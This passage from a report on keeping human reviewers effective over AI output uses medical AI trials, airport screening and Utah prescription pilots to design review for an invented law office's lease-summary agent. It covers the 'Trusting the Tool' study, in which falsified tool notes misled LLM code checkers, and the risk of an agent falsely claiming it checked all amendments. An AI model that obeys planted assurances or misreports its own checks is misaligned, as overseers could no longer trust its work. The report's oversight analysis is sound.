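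They measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the whole drop, doctors working without it found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000.

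The study can't establish that adopting the software caused the drop in the detection rate. All four centres adopted it, so there was no comparison group of doctors who carried on without it, and anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger (a median age of 59, against 62), which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men (45%, against 38%), which would tend to raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not fully adjust for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

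It is also unclear how much harm the drop did. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a harmful effect.

Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The 19 in the study averaged nearly 28 years of experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point adenomas out. One letter the journal published in response cites an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when they had AI assistance.

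The right training depends on whether a supervisor has lost a skill or stopped using it. In the lease office, a lawyer who has forgotten how amendments work needs to study them again, while one who has stopped looking for them needs to regain the habit of opening the file. Summarising leases herself could help with either problem, but she might go back to relying on the agent as soon as she returned to its summaries.

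van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title as the study, argue that shifting effort away from a task that software does reliably need not be harmful. A doctor might spend less time scanning for growths and more time making sure she has seen the whole bowel wall. They consider it unsafe only when institutions don't preserve the abilities people need if the software is absent or wrong. They recommend periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. These are reasonable proposals, but they come with no trial showing that such practice preserves skill, or how much of it a doctor needs.

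In a reply printed with the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, three of the study's researchers said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needs trials to find out whether the effect is real. They added that if doctors in existing trials of AI colonoscopy did worse without AI because they had become used to it, those trials would exaggerate the software's benefit.

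Scimex, a science news service, noted in its release on the study that all the doctors were experienced, so the results may not apply to everyone. Trainees could be affected differently, because they may never learn to do the task unaided. Concern has spread beyond colonoscopy. In June 2026, the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published *The Deskilling Effect*, an article on whether AI is eroding clinical competence.

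Supervisors need to be able to do a task unaided so they can recognize when the software is wrong, whereas many other AI users need that skill mainly when the software is unavailable. The lawyer in the invented office has to understand the lease well enough to know that 30 June is the wrong date, even though the agent is working normally.

### Accountability for accuracy

An office can also tell its supervisors that they will have to answer for their work. In the 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, described earlier, accountability reduced errors only when participants had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, not for a separate task.

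Results with professionals were less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues placed airline-style accountability demands on pilots in a flight simulator, the demands made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) likewise reported results for people who felt accountable, which is different from being told that they are.

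Pilots already know they will have to answer for a mistake, so an experimenter's reminder may add little. The same is probably true of lawyers, whose licences make them accountable. A law office might achieve more by having a partner pick a few signed summaries each week and ask the lawyer to show which document supports each deadline. The lawyer would then have a reason to look for that document before signing.

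### A programme for a new supervisor

Suppose the invented law office hires a lawyer to supervise its lease-summary agent. It could train her as follows:

| What she does | Tested or merely plausible? |
|---|---|
| Studies errors of omission and commission, using the amendment that moved a deadline from 30 June to 31 March | **Tested** on students, who followed fewer wrong instructions but made no fewer omissions |
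| Reviews 40 old files, ten of them with known errors, and learns after each batch what she missed | **Tested** on students in a spacecraft simulator; plausible for lawyers |
| Practises on every kind of failure, including missed amendments, misread clauses, wrong diary entries and emails to the wrong client | **Plausible**, because students became more careful only about the function they had seen fail |
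| Summarises two leases a week herself before opening the agent's versions | **Plausible** |
| Does a new set of practice files every three months, and whenever the vendor changes the agent | **Plausible** |
| Answers to a partner for the accuracy of her deadlines, not the number of files she signs | **Tested** in simulators, with mixed results; the partner's weekly questions are only plausible |

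The practice set needs a much higher error rate than real work has. At the agent's usual rate of 2%, 40 files would contain fewer than one error on average, and she would learn almost nothing from them. But the office should tell her that errors are much rarer in real work, so she doesn't conclude after a week with few errors that the agent has improved. It should also count how many of the 30 sound summaries she wrongly changes.

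At 15 minutes per file, the practice set takes ten hours. If an unaided summary takes 45 minutes, two a week add about six and a half hours a month. That time is well spent if it prevents even one $5,000 loss to a client each month, but the office can't assume that it will. To find out, it would need to compare the share of errors she catches before and after training, for example by planting known errors in her work and removing them before anyone uses it.

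The office shouldn't spend much of the training time telling the supervisor to verify everything. Skitka's students were told to do that and still followed more than half of the automated system's wrong instructions. The supervisor also needs time to use what she learns. If the office allows her one minute per summary, she won't be able to open the amendments she has learned to look for.

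## Which review procedures catch more errors?

Unlike training, a review procedure changes what a supervisor does while she is checking a file. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical research in which prompts at the moment of decision, such as checklists and time-outs, improved diagnosis more than lessons about bias did. The more promising procedures give the reviewer evidence that doesn't come from the software she is checking. Most of them take extra time, and for several, the evidence that they raise average scores is stronger than the evidence that they help people catch more errors.

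### Recording a judgement before seeing the output

A lawyer who has read a lease file and written down 31 March will probably notice if the agent's summary gives 30 June. If she reads the summary first, she may look only for something that confirms it.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea on 199 online volunteers. For each pictured meal, volunteers chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the starchiest ingredient and suggested replacing another. Some volunteers saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three slower designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

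| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| One of the three slower designs | 27% | 57% |

The three slower designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. The designs didn't differ significantly in their results, so the benefit may come from any pause for thought, such as a 30-second wait.

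People using the slower designs also did no better on the questions as a whole. The averages imply that they did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67%, against 72%), though that gap could be chance. A real gap would matter in the invented law office, where 98% of the summaries are sound. But a lawyer who disagrees with a summary can check the lease, while the volunteers couldn't look up the answer.

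Volunteers found the slower designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted their system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so an office that lets its lawyers choose the procedure they prefer may end up with a weak one. People who enjoy mental effort gained more from the slower designs. On the full task, which included choosing the best substitute, their score when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%.

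*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians an AI's diagnosis before and after they gave their own. The 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Of these, 27 could see the diagnosis from a customised version of GPT-4 before answering. The other 43 answered first with their usual reference sources, then saw the AI's answer and a comparison of the two, and could revise their own.

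The AI-first group scored 85% on average, and the answer-first group scored 82%, up from 75% before seeing the AI. The 3.0-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

This result is some evidence against the idea that answering first raises accuracy in general, but it is weak evidence about whether answering first helps people catch errors. Everett and colleagues used the AI's live answers, which scored 87% on their own, so a physician who deferred to them would usually have scored higher. Under those conditions, the study couldn't measure the full benefit of a procedure that makes people defer less. In the answer-first group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians saw the AI's view and fell in 12 (about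 8% of the total).

The order affected the AI as well. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer. A lawyer should therefore hide her own date from any system she asks for a second opinion.

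Answering before seeing the AI's output took physicians about a minute longer per case, but doing the same for leases would add much more time. At ten minutes per lease, recording the main terms would be a full-time job for the lawyer in the hypothetical office. Under that pressure, she might open the summary first and copy its date into the box. Even in a supervised one-hour session, six of the 43 physicians in Everett's study who were told to answer first didn't follow the instructions in at least one case. Software could lock the summary until she saves her entries, though she could still record the wrong date if she reads only the original lease.

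A supervisor may abandon an answer even after writing it down. The dermatologists described earlier answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the software disagreed.

### Warnings attached to each case

In Skitka's experiment, the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no reliable difference. A warning shown only on doubtful cases might help more, because the reviewer would know which cases to spend time on.

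Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a review procedure in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. According to the trial's registration, all 72 participating physicians had to have completed at least ten hours of training on language models. Each assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six.

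One group saw only the recommendations. The other first saw a notice of how accurately ChatGPT performs on standard medical tests, and then saw each recommendation with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light that turned red when confidence was low. The researchers produced these signals by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be anywhere from barely noticeable to about as large as the 14-point loss that planted errors caused in the earlier Lahore trial. The two trials used different physicians and conditions, so comparing them does not show that the warnings recover half of that loss.

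The trial can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the traffic light, because everyone in the second group received both. Perhaps the notice made them more careful in every case and the light added nothing. Or the light may have caused all the improvement, while the notice made people a little too trusting by quoting a high accuracy figure. Researchers would need four groups to find out: one with neither, one with only the notice, one with only the light, and one with both. This matters in practice because an office can write a notice once, but the light requires three extra models to assess every file.

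The average also combines cases where the advice was sound with cases where it was flawed, so some of the gain may have come from physicians accepting good recommendations when the light was green.

Marking a wrong summary green could do real damage. Suppose the invented office adds a light that turns red for 12 of its 20 wrong summaries and 49 of its 980 sound ones. The other 939 summaries are green, and eight of them are wrong. Before the light, the lawyer skimmed every summary and caught ten of the 20 errors. Now she properly checks only the 61 red files, which takes her about 15 hours, and catches 75% of their errors, or nine.

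If she keeps skimming the green files as before, she catches another four, for a total of 13. If she takes green to mean that she can stop reading, she catches only nine, one fewer than without the light. The office might do better to leave unflagged files blank, because a green mark looks like an approval.

### Explanations and source links

Explanations help when they make checking easier, but a reviewer may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the software is competent.

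Buçinca's meal experiment illustrates the risk. The display showed each substitute's estimated carbohydrate reduction and how similar it would taste. It also listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a careful volunteer could have noticed that the starchiest one was missing. But when the AI was wrong, only 8% of answers identified the right ingredient. Showing volunteers the AI's confidence in its doubtful suggestions made no significant difference.

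*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and others in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and others in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

The format of the AI's advice also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Step-by-step reasoning improved their answers most, while a list of possible diagnoses left them at greater risk of following wrong advice. Perhaps radiologists can check each step against the scan and find the mistake, whereas a list of diagnoses gives them little to check.

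The dermatology study of citations suggested that source links have a similar weakness. In the hypothetical office, a better display would include the earlier check for unopened documents and show the latest passage about renewal beside the date in the summary. This would take little of the lawyer's time, but she might glance at a tidy list of documents and feel that she had read them.

### A second human reviewer

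Breast screening has long relied on a second reader. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists in Germany read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference may settle difficult cases. European guidelines recommend double reading so that radiologists miss fewer cancers. But *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to sustain it because they have too few experienced breast radiologists.

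Even with two people reading each scan, the German breast cancer screening programme detected only about 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some cancers may not be visible on the scan, no matter how many people read it.

The benefit also shrinks if each person checks less because the other is there. Suppose a reviewer in the invented office catches 50% of the material errors when she works alone, but 30% when she knows that a colleague is checking too. Even if their misses are unrelated, two such reviewers together catch 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), about the same as one reviewer working alone.

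The evidence that people check automated work less carefully when someone else is also checking it is suggestive but thin. In Skitka's simulator, adding a second person made no reliable difference to the errors people made. Each person may have relaxed because the other was checking, or both may have trusted the same wrong instruction. *Cork v Smith* is a clearer example from practice. The senior associate gave the letter only a cursory look because the partner had already seen it.

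An office can make the second reviewer less likely to follow the first reviewer's decision by hiding it until she has recorded her own. The second reviewer should also work from the lease and its amendments, not just the summary. Because a proper second review takes as much work as the first, most offices could do one only for some files.

### A second AI as checker

A second software system can check every summary without getting tired, and its errors would matter less if they were unrelated to the first system's. But both systems may fail on a faint scan or an unusual clause, and both will miss an amendment that nobody put in the folder.

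Suppose the checker in the invented office normally catches 80% of the agent's errors. In one version, the checker is equally likely to miss an error whatever its cause. In the other, ten of the 20 errors come from documents that neither the agent nor any checker can read properly.

| Errors left, out of 20 | Unrelated misses | Ten errors that no checker can detect |
|---|---|---|
| After one checker | 4 | 12 |
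| After two checkers | About 1 | About 10 |

A second checker is almost useless if it misses the same errors as the first. An office that assumed its systems were independent would expect to release about one error but would actually release about ten. Buying the checker from another vendor may reduce the overlap, but it can't help if every system receives the same incomplete file.

A checker may also trust the first system's report on its own work. *Trusting the Tool* tested this with language models that looked for security flaws in computer code using notes from a program-analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. When the notes falsely listed a necessary safeguard as present, the share of real flaws the models found was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes. Accuracy never fell significantly when the notes falsely listed a safeguard as missing, apparently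 because the models searched for the safeguard and found it.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step and then showing the model which notes were false raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. A second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. *Trusting the Tool* also cites an experiment in which removing unverifiable comments from the code worked better than telling models to distrust them.

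For leases, the equivalent false assurance would be a note from the agent saying it had checked all amendments. The office should give the checker the original documents without that note, ask it to extract the renewal date itself, and then compare its answer with the agent's.

If the office uses several checkers, it should also keep their answers separate. Bokov and colleagues cite research showing that pressure to reach consensus in a group of AI agents can suppress a correct minority. Averaging the checkers' ratings can also hide a correct minority. If two models rate a summary 95% likely to be right and a third rates it 20%, the average is 70%, which looks fairly safe, although the third may be the only one that read the amendment correctly.

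Radiology offers some support for an independent AI check. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study by Dembrower and others, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so they couldn't rely on it. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the researchers found this arrangement better than the conventional one.

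Every extra checker also raises false alarms. If one wrongly flags 5% of the invented office's correct summaries, the lawyer has 49 more files to examine each month, which takes about 12 hours at 15 minutes per file.

### More attention for riskier cases

Risk-based review has better evidence from real work than the other procedures. In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial described earlier, software scored each examination in the AI-supported group for risk. Examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist, and those with high scores went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90% of examinations went to only one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

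Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
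| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the research team's own announcement, carries the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases" and reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could be due to chance. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. The higher share of cancers found at screening is firmer evidence of a benefit (p = 0.031).

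According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, MASAI's 44% saving in reading work depends on where the operator sets the risk threshold. Another clinic using the same software might therefore save much more or much less.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, which is the most important detail for other professions. The trial therefore supports moving from two reviewers to one on low-risk cases, but not removing the only reviewer, as a law office would do if its sole reviewer stopped opening routine leases. The trial also changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so it can't show how much of the result came from the allocation of readers.

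Risk-based review can still help when a supervisor doesn't have time to check everything thoroughly. Suppose the lawyer in the invented office has 100 hours a month, enough for 400 careful checks, which catch 75% of the errors in the files she reviews. If she picks the files at random, she can expect them to contain eight of the 20 errors, and to catch six of those.

Now suppose 200 files have amendments or poor scans, and these contain 14 of the errors. If she checks all 200, plus 200 of the remaining 800, she catches about 12 errors in the same 100 hours. But this works only if the office knows which files are risky. If the 200 files contain only four errors, the same error rate as the rest, she again catches only six.

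The agent's confidence would be a poor basis for sorting, because an agent that overlooks an amendment may still be fully confident about the date. The office would do better to use facts it can establish separately, such as the number of documents in the folder, unreadable pages, an approaching deadline, or the size of the business that would lose its premises. Under California's Guidance, the lawyer should still review the 600 other summaries, so she can use the risk score only to decide how closely to review each one.

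### A review sequence for one lease summary

The invented lease whose deadline moved from 30 June to 31 March can illustrate how these procedures work together. The agent's summary still gives 30 June, and the office doesn't let the agent send anything to the client until the review sequence is finished.

| Step | What happens with this lease | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software compares the documents in the folder with those the agent opened | It finds an unopened amendment | None from trials |
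| 2. The office assigns one lawyer to a simple file and two to a risky one | The amendment means two lawyers | Licensed radiologists, in MASAI |
| 3. The first lawyer reads the documents and records the main terms before she can open the summary | She records 31 March | Laboratory volunteers, for resisting wrong advice; licensed physicians scored about the same in either order |
| 4. A different AI extracts the terms from the documents alone | It also gives 31 March, or reports that it cannot read the scan | Licensed radiologists, for an independent AI reader; no trials with leases |
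| 5. The summary opens, with a warning beside any term on which the answers differ | The screen marks 30 June in red | Licensed physicians, though only for a warning combined with an accuracy notice |
| 6. The lawyer compares the passages behind each answer and corrects the summary | She sees that the amendment replaces clause 14 | Licensed physicians and radiologists, with results that depend on the kind of explanation |
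| 7. The second lawyer repeats step 3 without seeing the first lawyer's entries, and the two settle any difference | Both have 31 March | Established practice among licensed radiologists; student volunteers did no better with a partner |

The evidence from licensed professionals comes from medicine, and nobody has tested the sequence as a whole. It also takes a lot of lawyers' time. If one lawyer spends ten minutes on each of 800 simple files, and two lawyers spend 15 minutes each on every one of 200 risky files, the office needs about 233 hours a month. It would have to hire a second lawyer or accept fewer leases.

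An office that can't do either could start with step 1, which takes almost none of the lawyer's time and would have exposed this error on its own. It should then add step 3 for renewal deadlines, because an agent can open an amendment and still misread it.

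## How can a supervisor tell whether review is working?

The hypothetical law office could follow every step of its review sequence and still not know how many errors the lawyer misses. At the end of the month it has 1,000 signed summaries, whether she caught 18 of the agent's 20 material errors or only two. To find out, the office has to test the review, either by giving her summaries that contain known errors or by having someone else re-check summaries she has approved.

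### Why approvals and complaints are weak evidence

A signature proves only that someone signed, as *Cork v Smith* showed. A low complaint rate is also weak evidence that review is working, because a tenant with the wrong renewal date has no reason to complain until he tries to renew. If five tenants a month receive wrong dates and each has three years before he needs to act, the office could send out 180 incorrect summaries before the first complaint.

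A high approval rate also doesn't show whether review is working. If the lawyer approves 98% of 1,000 summaries, the 20 she rejected may be the only ones with errors, or they may all have been correct.

Doctronic's results in Utah show how hard such a figure is to interpret. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the second physician must have approved about two-thirds of the queried renewals. This second review could only raise the figure. Fierce Healthcare describes no second review of the renewals the first physician had approved, where any missed problems would be.

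The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is sensible because doctors differ over borderline cases, so no software could agree with all of them. But agreement can't show that the software asked the right questions. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that a renewal may depend on recent symptoms, laboratory monitoring and whether the patient takes the drug as directed.

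### Time per file and the rate of changes

A very short review time shows that a file wasn't properly reviewed. Nobody can read a 60-page lease in 40 seconds, and Cigna's doctors could not have studied a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But a file that stays open for 15 minutes may not have been read either, because the reviewer may have been on the phone or left it open knowing that a manager tracks review times. A long-term trend is more useful. If the lawyer's average falls from 12 minutes to four over six months, she may have become faster or stopped opening the amendments, and the filing system's records can help the office work out which.

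The rate of changes has a different weakness. Suppose the lawyer corrects 15 material errors in a month. That number depends on how many errors the agent made as well as how many she noticed:

| Errors the agent made | Share she caught | Corrections | Errors that reach clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 15 | 0 |
| 20 | 75% | 15 | 5 |
| 30 | 50% | 15 | 15 |

A fall in corrections is just as hard to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the lawyer may have stopped checking its work. The office also has to count material corrections separately from changes of wording, because otherwise a reviewer who makes only minor edits will appear thorough.

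### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known error that someone places in work under review to test whether the reviewer catches it, then removes before anyone uses the work. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends periodically inserting errors into AI output, tracking whether reviewers find them and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. The article reports no results from a company that has tried this.

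In the invented office, a second lawyer could run the test:

1. She picks a lease at random, checks the agent's summary against the file and corrects it if necessary.
2. She makes a copy with one material error, such as a deadline that an amendment has replaced.
3. She puts the copy in the reviewer's queue in place of the correct summary, and blocks the system from sending it or entering its dates in the diary.
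4. She records whether the reviewer catches the error, tells her the result and releases the correct summary.

Suppose she plants 20 errors a month for three months, and the reviewer catches 45 of the 60:

detection rate = seeded errors caught ÷ seeded errors planted = 45 ÷ 60 = 75%

With only 60 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's catch rate runs from about 63% to 84%. If she does equally well on the agent's own mistakes, she catches about 15 of the 20 each month, and about five reach clients. Given that interval, the average number reaching clients could be from three to seven a month.

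This estimate is only as good as the resemblance between seeded and real errors. The 60 results might break down as follows:

| Kind of error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Figure or date that doesn't match the lease | 20 | 19 |
| Misread clause | 20 | 17 |
| Missed amendment | 20 | 9 |

If 14 of the agent's 20 real errors are missed amendments and the other six are split evenly between the easier kinds, she catches about 12 and misses about eight. The office should therefore copy mistakes the agent has made, in roughly the same proportions, because an easy error such as an absurd rent would make reviewers look better than they are.

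Seeding also changes the reviewer's work. Twenty planted errors double the number she sees each month, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. She might do worse if the seeding stopped, so the office has a reason to keep seeding at a steady rate instead of relying on one trial. The office also needs to count the correct summaries she wrongly changes, because otherwise she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

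Coney also suggests asking reviewers to rate their confidence before and after they check the work. Seeded errors make those ratings more useful, because the office knows which answers were right. A reviewer who missed the error in a summary but was very confident about it needs help more urgently than one who was unsure and asked a colleague.

If the second lawyer plants a false date before the agent has finished, the agent may copy it into the diary and an email. She should wait until the agent is done, then plant the date in a copy that has no connection to the live diary. The false date must stay blocked even if the reviewer approves the summary. At the end of the month, someone should confirm that the office has removed all 20 planted errors.

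Reviewers should know in advance that the office plants errors, who will see their scores and what the scores are for. They should not know which files contain the planted errors. Managers also have to allow for luck. If the office plants 20 errors a month, a lawyer who catches 75% of errors on average will catch 12 or fewer in about one month in ten. Disciplining her for one such month would be unfair, and fear of discipline would give her a reason to hunt for planted errors instead of reading the leases.

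### Fictitious threats at airports

Airports have long used the same idea, under the name *threat image projection*. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report the threat, a message explains that it was fictitious. If he doesn't, a message explains that he missed one. The software records the result, so managers can estimate how often screeners detect bombs even though screeners almost never see a real one.

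*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports how the frequency of threats affected 125 newly trained American screeners in a test with simulated bags. At first, no more than one bag in 20 contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. Then half the bags contained one, and the screeners got feedback after each bag. Finally, threats became rare again. The screeners caught a larger share of the threats when threats were common, and they did better in the final stage than they had at the start.

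A burst of seeded errors with quick feedback might therefore improve a lawyer's detection rate as well as measure it. But the final round came soon after the burst, so the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. The screeners were also taking an assessment at the end of their training, when people are likely to be most careful. And a screener can find a gun in the image in front of them, whereas a lawyer has to open another document to find a missed amendment.

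### Re-checking approved files

The office can also ask a second lawyer to compare a random sample of approved summaries with the leases. This measures how many of the summaries clients receive are wrong, which is what they care about most, and it involves the agent's real mistakes. Coney recommends such audits too, along with analyzing why the reviewer let each error through.

Such audits need large samples because the remaining errors are rare. If five of the 1,000 approved summaries are wrong, the error rate is 0.5%, and a random sample of 150 files would have about a 47% chance of containing none of them (0.995^150). The second lawyer would spend 37.5 hours checking that sample at 15 minutes per file.

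| Approved summaries that are still wrong | Chance that 150 files show no error |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 5% | Less than 0.1% |

If the first lawyer caught nothing, 2% of the approved summaries would be wrong. A clean sample of 150 is therefore reasonable evidence that her review catches some errors, but it doesn't show that she catches 75% of them. To be 95% confident that no more than 0.5% of approved summaries are wrong, the office would need about 600 files without an error (0.995^600 is about 5%). Checking them would take 150 hours. If the second lawyer also misses a quarter of the errors, she would need to check about 800 files and find no errors.

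Preparing 60 seeded errors would take about 20 hours, at 20 minutes each, so seeding is a much quicker way to measure the reviewer. But a small random audit can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant, which seeding can't. The office could check 50 approved files a month to reach 600 in a year, though it can combine the months only if the agent and the review have stayed much the same.

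### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a licensee reviews every output before anyone uses it, and checks only a sample once the agent has performed well. Full review protects clients while the office knows least about the agent, and it provides the evidence for deciding whether to reduce checking. The hard part is setting the standard for reducing it before commercial pressure to do so builds.

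Garfield.Law, the debt-recovery firm in England, has published only an outline of its stages of review. The SRA said there would be greater oversight of claims during the launch. Co-founder Philip Young checked every output himself early on, but the Law Gazette noted that this would not be viable if the system became popular. He told Legal Futures that the firm could "track mathematically the quality of the results", but neither the interview nor the SRA's announcement gives an error rate, the number of claims he would check before moving to sampling, or the share he would sample later. An outsider therefore can't tell when sampling would be justified. The SRA did remove one risk by barring Garfield from proposing case law, which leaves less for a reviewer to catch.

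Utah published much more about Doctronic, including the agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed in October 2025. Press accounts of the agreement's three review phases differ from its text. Fortune (2026) reported a threshold of 250 renewals for each category of medication, followed by random sampling of 10%, but the agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients in all. Fierce Healthcare put the 10% sampling in the second phase, when the agreement still requires physicians to review every case. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, but readers who rely on either article could badly misjudge the amount of review.

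Utah officials promised the medical board that the software would have to show "consistent safety" before it left the first phase (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark.

In a later Utah pilot, Legion's software renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the software's agreement rate with physicians to exceed 98% for the first 250 requests and 99% for the next 1,000. Doctronic's rate would have missed the first threshold, whether counted as 91% or the more generous 97%. The comparison is rough, because Legion handles a narrower range of drugs and the two pilots may count agreement differently.

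A pass mark makes it harder to change the standard later, but software can still pass a 250-case test by luck. If physicians would dispute 3% of Legion's decisions in the long run, the software would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test, though it would almost certainly fail the second. Neither test helps if the physicians aren't looking closely, since reviewers who approve everything produce 100% agreement. The state could plant errors in the cases that physicians review, and allow the software to advance only if the physicians catch enough of them.

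The reported results from Doctronic are reassuring but limited. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where physicians disagreed with the software, Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". But a practitioner had to authorise every renewal in that period, so these results describe the software and a physician working together. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thought its safeguards greatly limited the risk to ordinary users. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

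Doctronic's own physicians supplied the early results. In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation or for publishing the findings. Utah has since published some results, begun a third-party evaluation and removed one drug from the list. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported that the state's newer health pilots would also have outside evaluators. Companies in three of those pilots need the state's written approval before moving to a later phase, according to *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA*, a French report. Outside evaluators will learn most if they contact some patients again, because the software's notes would not reveal a question it failed to ask.

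### When the model changes

The results of a staged release apply to the version that went through it. If the vendor replaces the model, the office knows much less about the new one, even if the product keeps its name. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned in a commentary reported by TechTarget that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption, with less scrutiny than it first received.

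Doctronic's plan includes regular updates and training that draws on clinical outcomes, but the agreement has no rule that sends a changed system back to the first phase. Physicians considered 31% of the software's referrals to them overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might spare patients an unnecessary delay, but the software would then approve cases it had previously passed to a physician, and its record on easier cases would be poor evidence of how well it handled them. The state's office said it was not rushing to make the software less cautious.

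Sampling may take too long to reveal a bad update. Suppose the invented office checks 100 summaries a month before its lawyer reviews them, and an update doubles the agent's error rate from 2% to 4%. The office would expect to find four errors instead of two, but in about 23% of months it would find two or fewer. By the time the increase was clear, clients might have received several months of worse work.

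When the vendor changes the model, the agent's instructions or its tools, the office should therefore return to reviewing every summary thoroughly before release. It could shorten that stage by first running the new version on 200 old leases for which it already knows the answers. Cosmetic changes, such as a new logo, wouldn't require any of this. The office's contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes and, if possible, to keep the old version available until the tests are finished.

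### What a review record should contain

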